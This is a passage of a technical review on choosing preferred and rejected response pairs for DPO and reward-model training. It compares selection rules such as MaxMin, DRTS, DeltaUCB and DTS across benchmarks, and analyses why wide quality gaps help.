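A and E may still be a hard pair for the model in training, even if the selector can predict the label and a reward model would gain little from it. DPO begins with the trained model identical to its reference copy, so the score $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is zero for every response. At that point, the trained model gives each response in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and A and E get the same weight in the loss as A and B. The weight on a pair shrinks only once the model has learned to separate the two responses.

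Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that pairs with large quality gaps were especially useful for training a reasoning model. They generated solutions to 16,500 maths problems with a 32-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model, labelled the larger model's solution as preferred, and had a judge rate both solutions on five aspects of reasoning. Training on as few as 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps matched or beat training on all the pairs. The most consistently useful gap was the difference in ratings for whether each step followed from the one before.

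They also kept the 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and made the model behind the preferred solutions stronger. Results on maths, the subject of the training problems, hardly changed, but results on science and code improved steadily. A stronger model increases both the gap and the quality of the preferred solution, so this experiment can't show which caused the improvement.

Whether the final answers were correct mattered surprisingly little. In a further test, Lee and colleagues took all the solutions from one model and sorted them only by whether the answer was right. Training to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones raised maths accuracy from about 71.1 to 73.0 per cent, but even the reverse preference gave a small improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model improves because the preferred response is better, at least if "better" means having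 the right answer.

### Do extreme pairs teach surface cues?

The runaway headings are an example of what can go wrong when preferred responses differ from rejected ones in style as well as quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for pairs that always come from the same two models.

Suppose someone has to guess which response is the preferred one and can see only whether each contains some feature, such as a bulleted list. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller one's, the best guess is right with probability

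$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses lists 80 per cent of the time and the smaller one 30 per cent, lists alone predict the label 75 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, because they still differ in how often they use lists. DPO can then reduce its loss by making the trained model use more lists.

Curci and colleagues found strong cues of this kind. In pairs from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B, the preferred response was longer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in a dataset that used many models and a judge. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length. But on maths problems, a classifier given only formatting still ranked the preferred response above the rejected one 83 per cent of the time, and did so every time for another pair of models.

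They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on both kinds of data, using the same prompts. The judged data from many models raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Geng and colleagues' recipe had succeeded with Tülu 3, but the two teams used different students, prompts and generating models, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

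Curci and colleagues did not remove the cues and train again, so their evidence linking the cues to poor results is indirect. They also tested whether more variety helps. When nine models generated the responses, still without a judge, three of the four trained models did better than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The results were still well below those from judged data.

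MaxMin, DRTS and DeltaUCB should be less vulnerable than DeltaQwen because they draw on 30 models from 12 families and an annotator decides every label, so no single model always writes the preferred response. However, according to Curci and colleagues' theory, a mixed pool removes a cue only if the cue is unrelated to quality. If strong models generally write longer answers than weak ones, the preferred response in a best-versus-worst pair will still usually be the longer one. Cui and colleagues tried to limit this in UltraFeedback by including models of several sizes from the same family, so that similar styles would appear at different levels of quality.

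### How far apart should the two responses be?

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations. The trained model improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two combinations left the model worse than it was before preference training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses were so much better than the trained model's own that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

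MaxMin, DRTS and DeltaUCB produced clearly better DPO-trained models than random selection, even though random pairs from Melikidze and colleagues' pools already have an average gap of 0.96 points. A gap of 0.55 points is therefore not enough everywhere. The teams used different judges, so a point may not mean the same thing on both scales. A gap between two models' averages also differs from a gap within each pair.

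Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the gap matters much less than the quality of the preferred response. They show that the ideal result of DPO, if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of seeing $y$ as the preferred and as the rejected response. A response that never appears among the preferred ones gets no boost, whatever the developer rejects. Replacing one kind of bad response with another changes the ratio mainly where $\pi_w$ is already small, so it may have little effect on the trained model.

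Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different pairings of these responses and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges how often the trained model's answers beat a reference model's.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
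| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response made a difference of 2.9 points, compared with 10.7 for changing the preferred one. Better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap between preferred and rejected responses was similar, while widening the gap added only about 1 point when the preferred responses were identical.

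Training on best-versus-worst pairs still gave the highest score on four of five benchmarks with the UltraFeedback prompts, but on a smaller dataset no choice of rejected response was consistently better. Pan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst.

Geng and colleagues used the same starting model but found that the quality of the preferred response stopped mattering once it reached the starting model's level. The two findings may be compatible. Some of Pan and colleagues' weaker preferred responses were probably below that level, where Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains. The measures also differ, since AlpacaEval 2 is only one of the eleven benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average.

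Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, give the most direct evidence against choosing the worst response. They sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from the model being trained and scored them with a reward model. As the number of samples grew, training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses did not steadily improve results and often made them worse.

To find out why, they marked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 pairings of these points. The best results usually came from a preferred response near $\mu + 2\sigma$ and a rejected one near $\mu - 2\sigma$. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than the usual pairing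 of maximum and minimum. Moving the rejected response up to $\mu + \sigma$ narrowed the gap and lowered the win rate to 34.6 per cent.

Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. In practice, they suggest using the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They treat the worst of five as an approximation of $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if the scores are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The exact score of the rejected response may therefore matter less than making sure it is neither the worst of a very large sample nor too close to the preferred response.

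The problem should be smaller in a pool of 30 than in one of 200. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 200 responses is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 30 is about 2.0 below, which is where Xiao and colleagues would choose the rejected response. But the scores in Melikidze and colleagues' pools are lopsided. A typical response scores about 4.0, the best 4.9 and the worst 1.6, so MaxMin may still reject responses that are too bad to be useful. DRTS and DeltaUCB sometimes miss the worst response, and the responses they reject score about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on average than those MaxMin rejects. If Xiao and colleagues' result carries over to pools from many models, some of those misses could help.

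## Which rule gives the best training data in a direct comparison?

The experiments on best-versus-worst pairs used different prompts, judges and starting models, so their results can't be used to rank the selection rules. Melikidze and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared nine rules using the same prompts, candidate pools and judge. The nine include dueling-bandit rules, an uncertainty rule and best-versus-worst rules. They tested each resulting dataset by training both a language model and a reward model on it.

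### How the comparison works

The main experiment uses about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback but none of its responses. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt. To add variety, each model gets a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest.

The judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores all the responses before any selection rule runs. When a rule picks a pair, the experimenters mark the higher-scoring response as preferred, except under DeltaQwen, where the larger model's response is always preferred. Labels based on these fixed scores are never circular, and the same pair always gets the same label, so they are more consistent than human labels would be. If anything, this should help the rules that choose close pairs, because human labels on such pairs would be partly random.

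Each rule produces one dataset. The starting model for all training is Tülu 3 8B SFT, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no preference training. One copy goes through DPO and then takes four tests:

- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (starting score 0.758);
- IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions (0.713);
- TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions (0.468);
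- AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against a reference model's answers (0.083).

Another copy becomes a reward model and is evaluated on RewardBench 2, where most items involve picking the one good response out of four. Its starting score is 0.290, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. This reward model is separate from the one that helps select pairs.

### The nine rules

Each result is a gain over the starting score, so +0.10 means a rise of ten percentage points. The second column is the mean gain across all four tests, and the third is the mean without AlpacaEval 2.

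| Rule | Mean gain after DPO | Without AlpacaEval 2 | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 | 1.63 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 | 2.59 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 | 3.32 |
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 | 0.94 |
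| DTS | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 | 0.27 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.51 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 | 0.18 |

After DPO, the rules fall into two groups. Four rules with a quality gap above 1.6 points gained at least 0.11, and the other five, with a gap below 1 point, gained less than 0.05. No rule had a gap between 0.96 and 1.63, so the experiment doesn't show where in that range the benefit appears. Within the top group, a larger gap did not bring a larger gain.

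DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses. Their preferred responses scored about 4.86 on average, only 0.06 or 0.07 below those of MaxMin. But training on their pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs, for both DPO and reward models.

DeltaUCB gained about five times as much as DTS after DPO, although it looks for the best-versus-worst pairs that Saha designed MaxInP to avoid.

#### Infomax and DeltaQwen

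Infomax barely improved the DPO model, but its reward model beat random selection's on RewardBench 2. It ranked first of the nine rules on factuality and safety in the category scores that Melikidze and colleagues published with their datasets. The difference is probably due in part to the low quality of Infomax's preferred responses, which average 3.67 points, barely above the 3.56 average of the responses that random selection rejects. A reward model can learn from a comparison between two mediocre responses, but DPO also makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one.

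Infomax searches all 435 pairs, so this comparison doesn't test MaxInP, which considers only responses that could still be the best. That restriction would exclude many of the weak, erratic responses that infomax chose, but it might leave pairs as close in quality as those from DTS, so it isn't obvious that MaxInP would do better.

DeltaQwen shows the opposite pattern, with the highest gain after DPO but by far the lowest result on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the low result to a lack of diversity, since every pair comes from the same two models. The surface cues that Curci and colleagues studied may also contribute, because learning to recognise the style of Qwen 3 32B helps little in ranking other models' responses.

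### How many pairs does each rule need?

Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback recipe or the dueling-bandit rules. Melikidze and colleagues report comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

The reduction in pairs needed was much smaller for reward models, at about a third. They needed about 40,000 pairs to match a reward model trained on the complete original UltraFeedback dataset.

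The one-sixth figure also needs care as a measure of efficiency. Random selection reached only +0.046 with all 60,000 prompts, so the experiment does not show how many random pairs would match DRTS's final result, or whether any number would. DRTS data seems to lead to a higher final level, which is a larger advantage than reaching the same level sooner.

The selector becomes good within only 78 rounds (5,000 pairs at 64 prompts per round), probably in large part because its ensemble is built on an already trained reward model. Melikidze and colleagues hope to reduce the cost of labels in expert fields and less common languages, where such a model may be far less reliable. They do not test this, because all their experiments use general-purpose prompts.

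### Do the results hold for other prompts?

They repeated the comparison with three more sets of prompts: 80,000 from a Skywork dataset for reward models, 140,000 from Skywork and UltraFeedback combined, and 272,000 from Tülu 3. The table gives the mean gain on the four tests after DPO. The last row shows the result of training on each dataset's original pairs.

| Rule | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Combined | Tülu 3 |
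|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.149 | +0.145 | +0.124 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.108 | +0.125 | +0.138 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.101 | +0.088 | +0.107 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.095 | +0.105 | +0.114 |
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.033 | +0.041 | +0.052 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | +0.036 | +0.048 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.012 | +0.015 | +0.020 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.012 | +0.013 | +0.017 |
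| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.008 | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| Original pairs | +0.037 | +0.044 | +0.041 | +0.043 |

The most dependable result of the experiment is that the same four rules rank highest every time, with infomax, DTS and MaxMinLCB at the bottom.

Among the top four rules, MaxMin beat both of the new ones, DRTS and DeltaUCB, on three of the four sets. On the Skywork prompts its lead over DRTS was only 0.007, just below the 0.008 that the experimenters treat as significant, but on the other two sets where it won, it led the better of the new rules by 0.020 and 0.024. Melikidze and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write on the project page that DRTS and DeltaUCB "consistently produce the strongest overall results". On every set, though, these two gave the best results after DPO among the rules that have exactly two responses per prompt annotated.

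DRTS gained less on the combined set than on UltraFeedback alone, even though the combined set contains all the UltraFeedback prompts and 80,000 others. This fits the finding that most of the benefit of DPO comes from the first several thousand pairs.

Results on RewardBench 2 vary more with the prompts:

| Rule | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Combined | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.262 | +0.292 | +0.383 |
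| MaxMin | +0.318 | +0.325 | +0.325 | +0.344 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.256 | +0.309 | +0.348 |
| Infomax | +0.297 | +0.244 | +0.300 | +0.306 |
| Random pair | +0.278 | +0.223 | +0.269 | +0.360 |
| Original pairs | +0.295 | +0.377 | +0.378 | +0.297 |

On the Tülu 3 prompts, random selection beat every rule except DeltaUCB. On the Skywork prompts, every rule did much worse than the original pairs, which the dataset's creators had curated for training reward models. DeltaQwen came last on all four sets, with gains between 0.085 and 0.153.

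### How much depends on one test?

The four tests count equally in the mean, but the gains on AlpacaEval 2 are far larger than those on the other three. With the UltraFeedback prompts, DRTS raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8 to 34 per cent, while scores on GSM8K (maths) and IFEval (instruction-following) each rose by about 5 points. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 56 per cent of DRTS's lead over random selection, TruthfulQA for 27 per cent, and GSM8K and IFEval together for about 17 per cent.

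Removing AlpacaEval 2 cuts DRTS's lead over random selection from 0.081 to 0.047 and MaxMin's from 0.065 to 0.016. It also moves DRTS ahead of DeltaQwen. Without AlpacaEval 2, the top four rules have average gains of 0.064 to 0.071 across all four sets of prompts, compared with 0.040 for random selection and at most 0.016 for infomax and the two dueling-bandit rules. Choosing pairs with a large quality gap still helps, but the differences among the rules that do this mostly disappear, including MaxMin's advantage over DRTS.

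The AlpacaEval 2 results need particular caution because a language model picks the winners and a language model also labelled the training pairs. If both judges favor long or heavily formatted answers, for example, a model could learn to score higher without becoming more useful. The other three tests depend less on a judge's preferences.

RewardBench 2 has a similar problem with its Focus category, which tests whether a reward model prefers answers that stay on topic. With the UltraFeedback prompts, DeltaUCB gained 0.553 on Focus and random selection gained 0.209. These are the mean gains with and without Focus, calculated from the category scores that Melikidze and colleagues published.

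| Rule | All six categories | Without Focus |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.296 |
| MaxMin | +0.318 | +0.285 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.292 |
| Infomax | +0.297 | +0.299 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | +0.287 | +0.307 |
| Random pair | +0.278 | +0.292 |

Outside Focus, the new rules have no real advantage over random selection, and the UltraFeedback recipe does slightly better than either. This also helps explain the result on the Tülu 3 prompts, where random selection gained 0.465 on Focus, so the other rules had less room to improve on it.

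### Do the results hold when the runs are repeated?

The main results come from one run per rule. Melikidze and colleagues also ran DRTS and DeltaUCB five times each with different random seeds, keeping the responses and the judge's scores fixed. All four averages were lower than the main results.

| Rule and measure | Main result | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS, after DPO | +0.127 | +0.114 | 0.006 |
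| DeltaUCB, after DPO | +0.120 | +0.101 | 0.006 |
| DRTS, RewardBench 2 | +0.312 | +0.277 | 0.025 |
| DeltaUCB, RewardBench 2 | +0.339 | +0.282 | 0.011 |

For DPO, this makes little difference to the comparison with random selection, because a lead of more than 0.05 is far too large to be noise when repeated runs differ by less than 0.01. But it removes the new rules' apparent advantage over MaxMin on the UltraFeedback prompts, because MaxMin's single result of +0.111 now falls between theirs.

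On the UltraFeedback prompts, there is no good evidence that DRTS or DeltaUCB produces better reward models than random pairs do. Random selection gained 0.278 in its single run, about the same as the five-run averages for the two new rules, and infomax gained 0.297. A fair comparison would need repeated runs of the other rules too, since training a reward model five times on the same data gave a standard deviation of 0.011.

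#### Do the settings match?

The averages may be lower because the repeated runs used different settings. Melikidze and colleagues tuned three settings of the selector separately for DPO and for reward models: the multiplier $\beta$ in the confidence bounds, the speed at which the anchor on each head weakens, and the number of earlier pairs on which the ensemble retrains. DeltaUCB worked best with $\beta = 2$ and up to 64,000 earlier pairs for DPO, but with $\beta = 1$ and up to 6,400 for reward models.

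The two main results for DeltaUCB come from different settings, and so from different datasets. A developer who collected one dataset for both purposes might not get both gains.

Melikidze and colleagues don't state which settings they used for the repeated runs. Using the DPO settings throughout could explain the lower scores on RewardBench 2, but then the gains after DPO should have matched the main results, and DeltaUCB's main result is about three standard deviations above its average in the repeated runs. If they used the reward-model settings, the RewardBench 2 scores should have matched, but the main result would be five standard deviations too high. A difference in settings can't easily explain both mismatches.

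The tuning probably explains some of the rest. The experimenters chose the settings using the same benchmarks they reported results on, so they were likely to select lucky runs. If the grid's 12 combinations were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would on average score 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. That would add about 0.010 to the results after DPO, where the shortfalls are 0.013 and 0.019. On RewardBench 2 it would add about 0.04 for DRTS, enough to cover its shortfall of 0.035, but only about 0.02 for DeltaUCB, whose shortfall is 0.057.

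Random selection, MaxMin and the UltraFeedback recipe don't use the ensemble, so they had no ensemble settings to tune and couldn't benefit from a lucky choice. Infomax, DTS and MaxMinLCB had the same opportunity as the new rules but still did worse than random selection after DPO, so a lack of tuning is not a good explanation for their results.

A separate DRTS run on the full pool gained 0.112 after DPO, close to the five-run average, so about +0.11 seems a better estimate for DRTS than the +0.127 in the main results. Scores on individual tests vary even more. In the DeltaUCB results that Melikidze and colleagues released with the datasets, the gain on GSM8K is 0.065, compared with 0.040 in the paper, although the overall means differ by only 0.003.

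All of these runs also use the same kind of ensemble. *RewardUQ* found no uncertainty method that was best everywhere, so a different method might change the results of any rule that depends on the ensemble's spread.

### Does the training method matter?

Melikidze and colleagues also trained models on the UltraFeedback prompts with two alternatives to DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas DPO always favours a larger margin. SimPO uses no frozen reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token, so longer responses don't score lower just because they have more tokens.

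| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.151 | +0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |

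DRTS is first with IPO and tied for first with SimPO, but its lead over random selection shrinks from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. In repeated runs, the standard deviation was 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO, so the SimPO lead could easily be chance. With SimPO, the UltraFeedback recipe matches DRTS, although it was worse than random selection with DPO.

For a developer with random pairs, changing the training method raised the gain more than changing the selection rule. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised it from 0.046 to 0.166, while keeping DPO and selecting pairs with DRTS raised it to 0.127. Most of this again came from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three tests, random pairs with SimPO gained 0.057 on average, less than the 0.083 for DRTS with DPO.

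The three methods also had different training settings. DPO used three passes through the data and four times the learning rate of IPO and SimPO, which used one pass each. Small-gap pairs may work better with fewer passes and a lower learning rate. If so, the differences between rules might also narrow under DPO with those settings.

DRTS and DeltaUCB approached their best results with far fewer labeled pairs than the other rules, so they keep an advantage when labels are scarce, even where the final results are close. Random selection, the UltraFeedback recipe and DTS did well with IPO and SimPO only when they had large datasets.

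DeltaQwen loses the most from the change. It has the highest gain with DPO but falls below random selection with both alternatives. It also produces weak reward models, so it is useful for a narrower purpose than its place in the main table suggests.

After training with IPO on pairs chosen by Infomax, the model's score on maths problems fell from 76 per cent to almost zero, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also fell to almost zero. This looks like a failed training run. One such result isn't enough to conclude that uncertain pairs are generally harmful with IPO, especially since the same pairs gave a small gain with SimPO.

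DTS is also less consistent than the DPO results suggest. With IPO, it slightly outperformed random selection, but MaxMinLCB, whose pairs have a similar quality gap, gained almost nothing. Nearly all of DTS's improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, where it scored highest of all the rules. Its IFEval score fell by 0.070.

### How much depends on the candidate pool?

A rule can select responses with a large quality gap only if the pool contains them. To test how much the pool matters, Melikidze and colleagues ran DRTS on the full pool and three smaller ones, then trained with DPO.

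| Models in the pool | Mean gain | Without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 | +0.069 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 | +0.070 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 | +0.062 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 | +0.002 |

When the pool was limited to the 15 largest models, which have at least 27 billion parameters, DRTS gained about as little as MaxMinLCB did with all 30. The strong models in that pool still provided good preferred responses, but there were no longer bad responses to reject.

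The 15 smallest models, from 0.5 to 23 billion parameters, worked much better than the 15 largest. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than pool size, and their results support this. On the three tests other than AlpacaEval 2, ten models did as well as all 30. The results also suggest that weak models are the more important part of the pool's diversity, since removing them hurt performance far more than removing the strong ones.

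Each of these results comes from a single run, and the researchers did not repeat the test with random selection. Random pairs might also improve in a pool with a higher share of weak models, because the average gap between paired responses would probably grow.

Qwen 3 235B judged all the candidate responses and also wrote some of them, so it may have rated its own too highly. That bias can't fully explain DRTS's success, because DRTS still gained 0.073 with the pool of the 15 smallest models, which doesn't include responses written by Qwen 3 235B.

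## Why can low regret produce weak training pairs?

DTS and MaxMinLCB found better preferred responses than random selection did, but the models trained on their pairs with DPO improved less. This is likely because keeping regret low requires the rejected response to be excellent too, and the difference between two excellent responses gives DPO little training signal.

### From low regret to a narrow gap

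Low average regret limits how far apart the two responses can be. If $R$ is the average regret of a pair in points, then

$$|r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)| \leq 2R$$

because neither response can score higher than the best one in the pool. At a regret of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2 points, and under Bradley-Terry an annotator prefers the better response at most 55 per cent of the time.

Conversely, choosing a pair with a four-point gap, such as A and E, adds at least two points of regret, so a rule that minimises regret learns to avoid such pairs.

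The labelling loop requires two different responses, so a low-regret rule can't pair the best response with itself and eventually pairs it with the runner-up instead.

A larger pool narrows the gap between the best and second-best responses. If scores are normally distributed, that gap averages 0.67 standard deviations in a pool of five and 0.43 in a pool of thirty. Meanwhile, the average gap between the best and worst responses grows from 2.3 to 4.1 standard deviations.

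Weak regret imposes no such limit. The problem comes from the average version, which DTS and MaxMinLCB were designed to keep low.

### How far does one pair move the model?

We can calculate the effect of a narrow gap from the average DPO gradient that Vu and colleagues used to criticise ActiveDPO. It is $(q-p)\,h$, where $q$ is the trained model's probability that the first response wins, $p$ is the annotator's, and $h$ is the direction in which the pair would change the weights. When DPO begins, $q$ is one half. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the expected push is

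$$\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,h$$

This is 0.07 for A and B, and 0.48 for A and E.

A single label moves the model equally far along $h$ in both cases, but when many labels concern the same kind of choice, opposing labels cancel. Suppose 100 prompts each produce a pair like A and B, with the same difference between the responses. About 57 labels move the model one way and 43 move it back, so the net effect is that of 14 unanimous labels. With 100 pairs like A and E, the split is about 98 to 2, so the net effect is that of 96.

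The push from A and B also reaches zero sooner, when the model gives A a 57 per cent chance of beating B. The push from A and E continues in the same direction until the model gives A a 98 per cent chance of beating E.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) choose prompts by a closely related quantity, preference variance. This is the average of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ over all pairs of responses to a prompt, with $p$ estimated by a separate reward model. It is low when all the responses are about equally good. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, using the dataset's original labels, gave better results than training on all of them. They selected prompts rather than pairs, but the result supports the idea that pairs with $p$ near $\tfrac12$ contribute little to DPO.

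The preference-variance theorem is weaker support. It bounds the size of the gradient using the preference variance computed from the trained model's own implied scores. Those scores are all equal when DPO begins, so the bound would be zero, even though the first labels from an outside annotator clearly change the model.

### Is label noise to blame?

The calculation assumes that the annotator sometimes prefers B to A. Melikidze and colleagues used a judge whose labels never change. In a test on 60,829 pairs, its fractional scores produced no ties, whereas whole-number scores tied 14.7 per cent of the time. If such a judge scores A even slightly higher than B, A wins every time. The probability $p$ is then 1 whether A is paired with B or with E, and the expected push is 0.5 for either pair.

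Melikidze and colleagues say large gaps work because they give a less noisy training signal. Random noise can't be the whole reason, because DTS and MaxMinLCB produced weak data even though their labels had none.

The judge may also make consistent mistakes. A judge that slightly overrates a response will do so every time, and a small error is enough to reverse the order of two close responses. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gives this explanation for an experiment that trained models on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with score differences of 1, 2, and 3 or more. On the last step of Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over several turns, the models scored 59.4, 59.8 and 61.3, respectively. On another benchmark, SysBench, differences of 2 and of 3 or more gave nearly identical results, and both beat a difference of 1 by about two to three points.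 Fewer judging errors at larger score differences would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of errors from other effects of a small difference.

Even a correct label on a close pair can move the model in an unhelpful direction. Suppose quality is the sum of accuracy and clarity. Response A is 2 points more accurate than response B, but B is 1.7 points clearer, so A is better by 0.3. Labelling A as better teaches the model to be more accurate but less clear. If the model moves in proportion to these differences, only about 8 per cent of its step is in the direction that raises quality fastest.

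If A beats E by 2.5 points on accuracy and 1.5 on clarity, the corresponding figure is 97 per cent, because both differences favour A. In general, two responses of similar quality can differ a great deal, but their differences must nearly cancel out. A model then mostly learns from the label how to trade one quality against another, or to prefer some feature unrelated to quality.

A result from Xiao and colleagues fits both explanations. They labelled pairs with a reward model, so those labels were also free of random noise. When they paired the highest-scoring response with one scoring two standard deviations above the mean, the training loss stopped falling early. They suggest that the model being trained could not tell the two responses apart. Either the reward model's distinctions between top-scoring responses were arbitrary, or they depended on differences that did not carry over from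 one prompt to the next. None of the 21 pairings made a model worse than it was before DPO, so close pairs in that experiment were weak training data but not harmful overall.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a third explanation. It separates the DPO gradient into a direction and a weight. The weight is the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome. The paper argues that when responses are of similar quality, the difference between the model's implied scores fluctuates around zero, so the weight varies widely and training becomes erratic. But small fluctuations would keep every weight close to one half. For the weight to range from 0.1 to 0.9, the difference would have to range from -2.2 to 2.2. I find the argument about direction more convincing, although nobody has tested it on the pairs that DTS selects.

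### Why isn't the widest gap always best?

A reward model has a different job from a DPO-trained model, and a different kind of pair can suit it. Suppose a reward model already has the right order and relative spacing of the responses. It only has to learn one number, the scale $s$, which determines how strongly a difference in quality affects the annotator's choice. If the true scale is 1 and the score difference is $x$, the annotator prefers the better response with probability $p=\sigma(x)$. The Fisher information that one label gives about the scale is

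$$x^2\,p(1-p)$$

The first factor is larger for wide gaps, and the second is larger for close contests. Their product is highest near $x=2.4$, where the better response wins 92 per cent of the time. At $x=0$ the information is zero, because the contest is even at every scale. At $x=8$ it is only 0.02, because a win is nearly certain across a wide range of scales.

| Pair | Score difference | Expected DPO push at the start | Information about the scale |
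|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| C and D | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| B and D | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| A and D | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| A and E | 4.0 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The pair A and E has the largest expected push, but the pair A and D gives about 50% more information about the scale. The pair A and B ranks last on both measures.

The expected push rises as the gap widens, but it soon levels off. Rejecting D instead of E narrows the gap by 1.5 points but lowers the push only from 0.48 to 0.42. This fits the small effect that Pan and colleagues found when they made the rejected response worse. They suggest that the more basic benefit of contrast is to encourage better preferred responses.

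The expected push also does not account for surface cues, because it measures how consistently the labels push along $h$, not whether $h$ is a good direction. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of how useful a response pair is for training and cites such irrelevant differences as one reason a larger gap is not always desirable.

#### More than one unknown

A real reward model has to learn many weights, and then even a tie can be informative. Return to accuracy and clarity, and suppose that each truly counts for one point but the reward model doesn't know this. Here are two possible comparisons:

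- One response is 2 points more accurate and the other is 2 points clearer. They are evenly matched, and the label gives 2 units of information about how much accuracy counts relative to clarity.
- One response is 2 points better on both. It wins 98 per cent of the time, and the label gives 0.14 units of information about how much the two count together.

The tie gives 14 times as much information, but only about the trade-off between accuracy and clarity. A reward model trained entirely on such ties could learn that the two count equally without learning that either is desirable, so it also needs some pairs in which one response is clearly better.

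This may partly explain why random selection and infomax produced good reward models but weak DPO data. Their pairs cover many kinds of difference, whereas DTS and MaxMinLCB mostly select pairs of top responses that are close in quality, which provide little information about what makes a response bad.

### Does low regret at least find the best response quickly?

Low regret may not be the quickest way to the best response when only the final choice counts. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study this situation for ordinary bandits, where the learner tries one option at a time. They distinguish two measures:

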